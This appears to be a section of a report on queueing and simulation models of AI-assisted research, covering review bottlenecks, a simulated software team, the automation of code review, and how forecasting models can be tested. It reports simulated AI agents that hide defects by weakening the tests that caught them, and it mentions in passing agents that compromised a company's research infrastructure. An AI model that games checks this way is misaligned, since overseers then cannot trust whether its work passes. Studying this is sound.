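Suppose one reviewer handles work in the order it arrives. Items arrive at random, and a review takes *τ* hours on average, with the same exponential distribution as in the earlier queue. Let *ρ* be the reviewer's load, the average number of hours of review work that arrive per hour. When *ρ* is below 1, it is also the share of time the reviewer is busy.

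The balancing argument used earlier for three experiments shows that a new item finds *n* others ahead of it with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^*n*. On average it finds ρ/(1 − ρ). Each of these needs another *τ* hours on average, even the one already under review, because with an exponential distribution the time already spent gives no clue to the time remaining. So:

average wait = *τ* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

If a review takes an hour, the average wait is 1 hour at a load of 50%, 4 hours at 80%, 9 hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. Doubling the load from 45% to 90% makes the wait 11 times as long. At 90%, a third of items wait more than 10 hours. At 100% or more, the queue grows as long as work keeps arriving at that rate.

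The waits come from randomness. If an item arrived exactly every 65 minutes and each review took exactly an hour, no item would wait, even though the reviewer would be busy 92% of the time. When items arrive at random, the reviewer sometimes has nothing to do, and can't use that idle time to review items that arrive in a later rush.

### Alenezi's simulated software team

Alenezi's simulation, which has paired runs with and without AI, includes eight developers who write changes to a program. Reviewers check the changes in order of arrival, automatic tests look for remaining defects, and a scheduled release sends users everything that is ready. The low-capability version of the team has two reviewers, tests that catch 55% of the defects that reach them, and a release every 16 working hours. The high-capability version has four reviewers, tests that catch 85%, and a release every 2 hours,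 and its developers keep changes small.

When AI writes a change in the low-capability team, Alenezi assumes that:

- writing it takes 40% less time;
- it is 50% longer;
- it has 35% more defects per line;
- a reviewer needs 30% more time for a change of the same length;
- the reviewer is 20% less likely to spot each defect in a change of that length.

The high-capability team has the same settings, except that AI makes its changes only 15% longer.

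Under these assumptions, an AI-written change takes 1.5^0.7 × 1.3 = 1.73 times as long to review, because review time in the simulation rises with the 0.7 power of a change's length. Developers always have more to do, so if AI writes everything, they produce 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many changes. The reviewers' load is therefore 1.67 × 1.73 = 2.9 times as high. Without AI, the two reviewers are busy 37% of the time, so the higher load would take just over 100% of their time.

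| Share of changes written by AI | Load on the two reviewers | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.1 hours |
| 25% | 48% | 0.3 hours |
| 50% | 62% | 0.8 hours |
| 75% | 81% | 2.7 hours |
| 90% | 94% | 10.7 hours |
| 100% | About 100% | 72 hours |

The last row comes from the main experiment, which gives 2.8 hours at 75%. The other rows come from a separate set of runs. The 72-hour figure depends on the length of the simulation, because the queue was still growing when the simulated year ended.

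The main experiment measures lead time, the median time from a developer's first saved work on a change to its release. When AI wrote 75% of the code, lead time rose from 15.7 to 17.4 hours in the low-capability team but fell from 5.6 to 4.9 hours in the high-capability team. When AI wrote all the code, lead time in the low-capability team reached at least 82 hours.

To find the causes, Alenezi switched six effects of AI on and off in all 64 combinations. In the low-capability team, longer changes added 7.8% to lead time and slower reviewing added 6.5%, while faster writing reduced it by only 4.6%. In the high-capability team, whose reviewers had time to spare, faster writing reduced lead time by 19%.

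Lead time doesn't measure all of the damage. The low-capability team went from 3.6 releases a week to 5.2, but all the extra releases were repairs, and planned releases stayed at 2.5. Failed releases roughly doubled in both teams, from 0.85 to 1.64 a week in one and from 0.31 to 0.63 in the other.

The results depend heavily on whether developers use the time they save to write more changes. In a variant with fixed demand, they start changes at the old human pace even though AI writes each one faster. The low-capability team's lead time then falls slightly, to 15.3 hours, because no extra work reaches the reviewers. Its releases still fail more often, 29.6% of the time compared with 23.5% without AI. AI research is probably closer to the main version, since a company, like Lifland's teams, can nearly always think of another experiment.

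### Agents that test and repair

Alenezi models AI agents separately from AI-written code. The agents write tests, repair changes that fail them, speed up releases, and help diagnose and undo failures, but they don't do reviews. With agents at 75% of their full effect and no AI-written code, lead time fell by 22% in the low-capability team and 8% in the high-capability team, and both teams recovered from failures about a third faster.

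But the agents sometimes hide a defect instead of fixing it, for example by weakening the test that caught it. Alenezi assumes they do this with 15% of the defects they are supposed to repair. This hurt the high-capability team more because its better tests caught more defects for the agents to hide. Its failed releases rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, while the low-capability team's fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81.

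This problem could easily be worse in research. If an agent makes a broken experiment look successful, the company will have a wrong belief about what works, and no customer complaints will reveal the error.

### How far to trust the simulation

Alenezi distinguishes the model's results from evidence about real teams. Nobody has measured any of the AI settings directly, and the two modeled teams are plausible extremes rather than descriptions of real teams. His 600 draws of the settings therefore cover wide ranges, including some in which AI slows developers down.

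AI-written code raised the failure rate in about 97% of the draws for both teams. Lead time fell in only 13% of draws for the low-capability team and 57% for the high-capability team, including every high-capability draw where AI cut writing time by more than 30%. Whether agents lowered the high-capability team's failure rate depended almost entirely on how often they hid defects. Agents lowered it in every draw where they hid defects less than 5% of the time, but in only 2.5% of draws where they did so at least 20% of the time. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the draws, so they aren't probabilities that a claim is true of real teams.

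He also checked the code. When AI wrote nothing, changing the settings for AI-written code left every output unchanged. When he disabled all six effects, runs with 75% AI-written code matched runs with none. Simulated waits for review were 16–33% shorter than a standard queueing approximation gives but rose just as steeply. He attributes the gap partly to the developers, who each finish one change before starting another and so don't send work to reviewers at random times. These checks are good evidence that the program implements its rules correctly, but they provide no evidence that real teams work that way.

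Field evidence is scarce. Only one published before-and-after study has been found that includes all four classic measures of software delivery, and it covers 42 changes by a single team. By one estimate, researchers would need to follow about 50 teams for a year to detect an effect on failure rates as large as the simulated one, and about 400 to tell whether capable teams suffer less.

### What companies do when reviewers fall behind

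*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company avoided a 72-hour queue by changing its review process. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment held steady at about half.

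He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that undid earlier ones, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month. That fits Alenezi's assumption that AI-written code is slower to review, but the labels weren't assigned at random, and the AI-written changes may have been harder.

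Other companies have also automated some of their code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports on a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. The median review took 35% less time than for changes that people reviewed, no doubt partly because the system handles the low-risk ones. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar split, in which Claude checks style, bugs and tests, and people review where their expertise matters.

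AI can shorten other queues for human help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours.

A simulation with a fixed rule for human review shows what would happen if nobody reacted to the wait. For a forecast, the modeller also needs a rule for when a company starts to skip reviews or hand them to AI, and an estimate of how many more errors then get through.

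### Hand-offs and the order of tasks

Simulations of other kinds of research show how much small delays between stages can lengthen a project. *A Discrete-Event Simulation to Explore Disaggregation of Biotechnology Research and Development Workflows* (Hanson, Morris and colleagues, 2023) models the engineering of a protein at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. In the model, a project moves through a series of operations, any of which can fail and send it back to an earlier one.

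The average project took 294 days when a single organisation did everything, 221 days when specialist firms handled each operation, and 177 days when those firms also shared common standards. These savings follow largely from the inputs, because experts had told the modellers to expect specialists to work about 23% faster.

Adding one day to each hand-off made the average project 30 days longer. This implies about 30 hand-offs per project, including the repeats when work fails and has to go through the same stages again. To make up for the extra day per hand-off, every operation would have to be 10–15% faster.

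A fixed delay also matters more when the rest of the work takes less time. Suppose a team in the running example can't start its next experiment until someone has approved the last one, and approval takes a week. Without AI, this adds a week to a 6-week experiment. With a 5-fold task speedup, the experiment takes 2.8 weeks, so waiting a week for approval makes it more than a third longer.

The main runs of the protein model have no queues. In a preliminary test with queues, a new project began every five days on average and competed with the others for each operation. When every operation could handle 15 projects at once, there was hardly any waiting. Reducing the capacity of just one operation to 5 projects caused nearly as much delay as reducing them all to 5. At an AI company, human review could be the operation with limited capacity.

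Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025) modelled how the order of tasks affects a project in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*. Their invented project has 15 tasks and five staff, and each task has a fixed chance of failing review and needing more work. Doing the tasks strictly in sequence cut the time tasks spent in rework by 88%, from 25 task-weeks to 3, but more than doubled the project's length.

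Pessoa and colleagues attribute the 88% to errors spreading between overlapping tasks. But the rules they describe don't include such spreading, and total time in review fell by only 10%, so nearly as many tasks must have gone through review. Returned tasks may instead have waited longer for someone to pick them up when many were open at once. The durations are also unreliable, since the same five-person sequential project takes 171, 208 or 264 weeks in different parts of the paper.

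The model can't represent a review queue, because each internal review takes exactly one week and each client review two and a half, however many tasks are waiting. It does show that a minor scheduling rule can make a simulation fail. When each person had to keep a task until it passed every review, sequential teams of three, seven and ten people never finished, though one person working alone did. Lifland's rules for idle teams could cause a similar problem.

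### A review panel in the running example

Suppose the ten teams in the running example must send every analysed result to one review panel, and the algorithms improve only when the panel approves a result. A review takes half a working day on average, or 0.1 weeks, so the panel can handle 10 results a week. These numbers are also invented. The teams run other experiments while they wait. The table uses the throughput calculated earlier for fixed durations and assumes that results reach the panel at random times.

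| Task speedup | Results per week | Load on the panel | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 25% | 0.03 weeks |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 0.1 weeks |
| 3 | 7.5 | 75% | 0.3 weeks |
| 3.8 | 9.5 | 95% | 1.9 weeks |
| 5 | 10.7 | 107% | Keeps growing |
| 30 | 14.1 | 141% | Keeps growing |

With a 5-fold speedup, 37 results are waiting for review after a year, and a new one waits nearly 4 weeks. With a 30-fold speedup, 211 are waiting and a new one waits 21 weeks. The company can adopt at most 10 results a week, which is 4 times the original rate, although the runs alone would allow 6 times that rate. If each result has a logarithmic gain of 0.02, as in the earlier feedback calculation, review lowers the limit on growth from 0.30 to 0.20 a week.

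The company would have little warning before the panel fell behind. In that calculation, the task speedup reached 2 in week 20 and 4 in week 30. The panel would still clear results in about a day in week 20, including waiting time, but would be unable to keep up by about week 30.

The panel could do better by choosing what to review. Suppose the teams produce 15 results a week, the most their runs allow, and the panel ignores the least promising third. If gains are lognormal with a spread of 1, the other two thirds account for 92% of the total gain, and growth falls only to about 0.28. But the panel would have to know which results were valuable before reviewing them.

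If AI also made the panel's reviews more than 1.5 times as fast, the panel would always keep up. But if AI-produced results took 1.73 times as long to review, as the AI-written changes did in Alenezi's low-capability team, the panel would fall behind once the task speedup passed 2.3.

Long runs limit the ten teams to 15 results a week however fast the AI gets, so a panel that can review more than that will keep up. Nothing comparable limits the output of Alenezi's developers in software delivery. Reviewers would lose this protection if runs got shorter. Halving the runtime would let the teams produce up to 30 results a week, but if the panel could review only 10, none of the increase would reach the company's algorithms.

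Mistakes also do more harm in AI research than in ordinary software development. A software team's tests take about half an hour in the simulation, while a bug in an experiment can waste a two-week run, so an AI company has more reason to review code before it runs. Unlike a defect in ordinary software, a bad result that gets past the panel can also make the developers' own tools worse, because the company may build it into the next model, which then helps with all the later research and perhaps with the reviewing too.

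A company could have each team, rather than a panel, check its own AI's work. If checking took half a week per experiment and AI couldn't speed it up, a 5-fold speedup of everything else would raise throughput 3.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. Lifland's program could represent this with a fourth kind of team work whose speedup stays at 1, and wouldn't need a new queue.

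## How could such a model be tested?

In simulation research, *verification* means checking that a program follows its own rules, and *validation* means checking that those rules resemble the real system closely enough for the model's purpose. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) describes tests for both. A program can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, code that ranks experiments exactly as Lifland's note describes would pass verification. But it could fail validation, because the rule can favour a small, quick gain over a much more valuable one, and a sensible research team wouldn't choose experiments this way.

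### Does the code follow its rules?

The simplest check of Lifland's program is to turn off AI's help by setting every task speedup and the monitoring factor to 1. With the running example's durations, each team should then complete one experiment every 4 weeks, however capable the company's AI becomes. If the company buys processors faster and the random draws stay the same, effective compute should rise but algorithmic efficiency should not change. If it does change, some part of the feedback loop is still on. Alenezi's check, which disables all six effects of AI, follows the same logic.

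Sargent also recommends extreme settings, because the right answer is often known in advance. The table gives some for the running example.

| Setting | Correct result for each team |
|---|---|
| No AI help, and only one run allowed at a time | One experiment every 6 weeks |
| Enormous task speedups | Close to 1.5 experiments a week |
| Runs that take no time, with a 5-fold task speedup | 1.25 experiments a week |
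| Every efficiency multiplier equal to 1 | Algorithmic efficiency never changes |

Another of his techniques is to trace one item through the program. Without AI, experiment B should take eight weeks, including two while its result waits for the team. A trace would also show if a team had reached the running limit and never started work again, which the note's rules allow if read literally.

The program should also agree with the earlier queueing formula if the durations are exponential and the team analyses each result and prepares its replacement as a single task. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, call this kind of comparison benchmarking and consider it an essential step in writing the code. But they point out that a program and a formula can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the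 world.

### Does the model resemble research?

A model only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, advise modellers to decide how much error they can accept before or soon after they start building the model. They also warn that a model can be accurate enough under some conditions but not others. Lifland's program could therefore describe a company without AI very well but become inaccurate once AI does much of the work.

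Modellers can, at least in principle, collect data on today's AI companies, but not on a company whose AI works 30 times as fast as people. When a system can't be observed, Sargent and colleagues recommend exploring the model's behaviour thoroughly and comparing it with other models, though they say this usually can't produce high confidence in the model.

A modeller could apply one of Sargent's tests to a simulation of today's companies by checking whether experts can tell its output from real records. For example, the modeller could give researchers a mix of real and simulated diaries of a team's last three months. The researchers would probably spot the simulated ones quickly, because in Lifland's model no experiment gives a disappointing result and no team abandons an experiment.

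Records from computing clusters allow a rougher comparison. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters on which fewer than 5% of jobs ran for more than a day. If runtimes were lognormal with a median of 2 weeks and a *σ* of 0.8, as in the earlier example, only about one run in 2,000 would finish within a day. A simulated experiment of that kind therefore can't correspond to a single job. It might correspond to a long series of jobs, especially as most jobs on both clusters were evaluations, which test a model instead of training it. But then the "runtime" would include gaps while someone looks at one job and launches the next, which faster researchers could shorten.

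The shape of the distribution looks more realistic. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models, found that most jobs finished quickly but that the runtimes of large jobs had a long upper tail. The 2024 study also found that evaluation jobs waited longest for processors, even though they were the shortest jobs and needed the fewest processors. Lifland's model doesn't include this wait.

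### Why fitting the past doesn't fix the forecast

Lifland set the model's constants so that the median run without automation would "look reasonably accurate", according to *Pseudocode for the model*. The note doesn't say what he compared the run with or how close it had to be. His scratch notes show he wanted to validate the model against past data to some extent, perhaps using curves from the research group Epoch AI.

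Even a perfect fit to past data would not settle the forecast. Suppose one modeller assumes that runs take 2 weeks and another assumes 6. In both versions, the team completes one experiment every 4 weeks without AI, because its own work is the bottleneck. The first result arrives three weeks later in the 6-week version, but after that results arrive at the same rate in both.

| Task speedup | Throughput gain with 2-week runs | Throughput gain with 6-week runs |
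|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 6 | 2 |

The two versions still agree when AI makes the team a third faster, so even data from the early period of AI assistance couldn't distinguish between them. After that, they diverge towards ceilings of 6 and 2.

The same problem occurs in models of disease. *Incorporating additional evidence as prior information to resolve non-identifiability* (2024) gives the example of data on how many people are ill at a given time. The data could fit a disease that people develop and recover from quickly, or one where both happen slowly. More data of the same kind won't help, but following some patients to see how long they take to recover will. The equivalent for Lifland's model is to time the runs.

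A modeller also can't rely on the usual protection against overfitting, which is to test the model on held-back data. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) explains that people usually build simulations to study settings nobody has tried, for which no test data exist. If the held-back data also came from before AI assistance, both the 2-week and the 6-week versions would pass the test.

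A forecast may not be reliable even if several fitted models have similar constants. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) reports 500 models for each set of population records, all of which fitted about equally well. In one three-species example, two models whose constants had a correlation of 0.9 made quite different predictions within three time steps, while two with very different constants made similar predictions. A modeller should therefore run many well-fitting versions forward and report how widely their forecasts vary.

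Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because either the model had misrepresented the system from the start or the system had changed in a way the modellers hadn't anticipated. Forecasts of AI research could fail for either reason, and the second is especially relevant because these forecasts try to predict how the research system will change.

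Past data are even less help with the schedule that converts effective compute into task speedups. Every speedup was 1 before AI assistance, so calibrating the model to that period never uses the schedule. A schedule in which the speedup is the square root of effective compute would fit the period as well as one in which it is the cube root. In his scratch notes, Lifland expects to be able to fit the relationship between computing and a model's prediction error fairly well to history. But he calls getting from prediction error to a speedup in AI research a "huge difficulty", and expects to have to make up some of the steps in between. Data from 2026 can test the schedule only up to today's level of AI.

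### When all the runs agree

Repeating a simulation with new random draws shows how much luck matters if the model is right. Sargent treats a very wide spread of results across runs as a reason to question them. A narrow spread is not evidence that the model is right, because every run uses the same rules.

The earlier calculation of training delays shows how much a single rule can matter. In week 48, the task speedup was 38 if better algorithms helped the teams at once, but 2.7 if the teams had to wait for a new model that took 12 weeks to train. With random durations, a thousand runs of the version without the delay would scatter around 38, and probably none would come close to 2.7, so their spread would not show that a rule was missing.

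Varying the constants as well as the random draws helps, but neither can add a missing rule. The AI Futures Project's August simulations varied the constants, but still implied that the acceleration its forecasters later inferred from METR's report was very unlikely.

### A test the model could fail

A much stronger test would use an AI company's own records. The modeller would fit the program to logs, up to some cut-off date, of how long each experiment spent being designed, waiting for processors, running and being analysed. The modeller would then use the program to predict throughput and progress for the following months.

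The first half of 2026 would be a good period for fitting a model of OpenAI, because the way its researchers worked changed so much around the middle of the year. According to OpenAI, its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for each human workday. A model that merely extended the earlier pattern would probably predict the later months badly.

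The predictions can differ a lot. Suppose the logs up to June match the running example and agents then make the teams' own work 3 times as fast. Lifland's program would predict 3 times the throughput, while the smooth function with the same ceiling of 6 and a *ρ* of −0.155 would predict only 1.3 times. Over half a year, ten teams would complete about 195 experiments by the first prediction and about 83 by the second. Chance should change the total by no more than about 30 either way, so the result could be clear evidence against at least one of the models.

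If the prediction failed, the modeller would want to know which part was wrong, so it would be best to test the parts separately:

1. Give the program the real task times from after the cut-off, and have it predict only throughput. This tests the rules for queues and scheduling.
2. Have it predict the task times too, from the company's effective compute. This tests the speedup schedule.
3. Have it predict algorithmic progress. This tests the gain per experiment and the way teams choose experiments.

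Sargent and colleagues describe a case in which the output of a simulated computer system differed from that of the real one. The mismatch led to the discovery that the real computer chose its next job by a different rule from the one in its description. Research teams may also follow different rules from those they describe.

Progress would be the hardest prediction to check. METR had a year of accelerated progress at Anthropic to study and still couldn't estimate the speedup precisely. Half a year of data could probably reveal only large errors in a prediction of progress.

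The modeller would also have to accept a failed test. Oreskes and colleagues describe a common practice in which modellers fit a model to half of their data, find that it does poorly on the other half, and adjust it until it does well. The second half is then part of the calibration, so a real test needs new data. To prevent this, the modeller could publish the program, the predictions and the acceptable error before seeing the later logs.

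Pauses in experiments offer another test, because the output a company loses during one indicates whether its people or its runs are the bottleneck. In the running example without AI, a two-week halt to all runs would not reduce output, because each result already waits two weeks for the team. With a 5-fold task speedup, the same halt would mean about two fewer experiments per team. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That pause would be hard to interpret, though, because it covered only some of the company's work and researchers could use processors for other things.

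Passing the test would support the model only under the conditions tested. With 2-week runs, a team that works 3 times as fast is still the bottleneck, so the ceiling of 6 would not have affected the result. The company would need to repeat the test as its AI improved.

### The records a test needs

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of design, coding and analysis for each experiment | Serial time and task speedups | A section on how researchers divide their time in OpenAI's November report |
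| Time each run waits for processors | Whether computing holds teams up | Delays by type of job on the two clusters in the 2024 study |
| When each run starts and ends, and why it stops | Runtime and the monitoring factor | Durations of single jobs in both cluster studies |
| How many runs each team has going | The running limit | Apparently nothing |
| Experiments completed | Throughput | OpenAI's trend per active experimenter since January 2025 |
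| Processors given to each project | The effect of more or less computing | OpenAI's allotments by class of model in summer 2026, for reinforcement learning only |
| Efficiency gained from each result | The gain per experiment | Apparently nothing |

Companies probably have many of these records already, since the software that assigns processors must log when each job starts and ends. Grouping jobs into experiments and linking them to the hours people spent on them would be harder. Chan and colleagues think companies could break down their computing use by activity fairly easily, although they would need a system for classifying it. Tracking researchers' time would take more work, partly because of privacy.

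A company wouldn't have to publish its logs. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing commercially sensitive measurements only with outside auditors or government officials. An auditor could run the program on the private records and publish only how far off its predictions were. An outside audit would also help because most models are approved by the people who built them. Sargent thinks it is usually better to leave that decision to the model's users or an independent team.

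### The case for an untested model

Someone could object that such a model is useless until a company opens its records, because nobody can check its forecasts and a modeller can get almost any ceiling by choosing the runtime.

Oreskes and colleagues think models are valuable mainly as guides to further study, because varying the inputs shows where data are most needed. In the running example without AI, halving the serial time doubles throughput, while halving the runtime changes nothing. With a 30-fold task speedup, halving the serial time adds only 3%, while halving the runtime adds 88%. A company that wants to know how fast its research could eventually go should therefore time its runs before it surveys its staff about coding. This advice holds for a wide range of inputs, and a company can follow it without believing the model's forecasts.

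An untested model with an invented speedup schedule gives no good reason to expect a particular ceiling or date. It can still help rank which quantities are most worth measuring, but only among those it contains. Lifland's program, for example, leaves out how long runs wait for processors, so varying its inputs can't show whether that wait is worth measuring, even though it could matter most.
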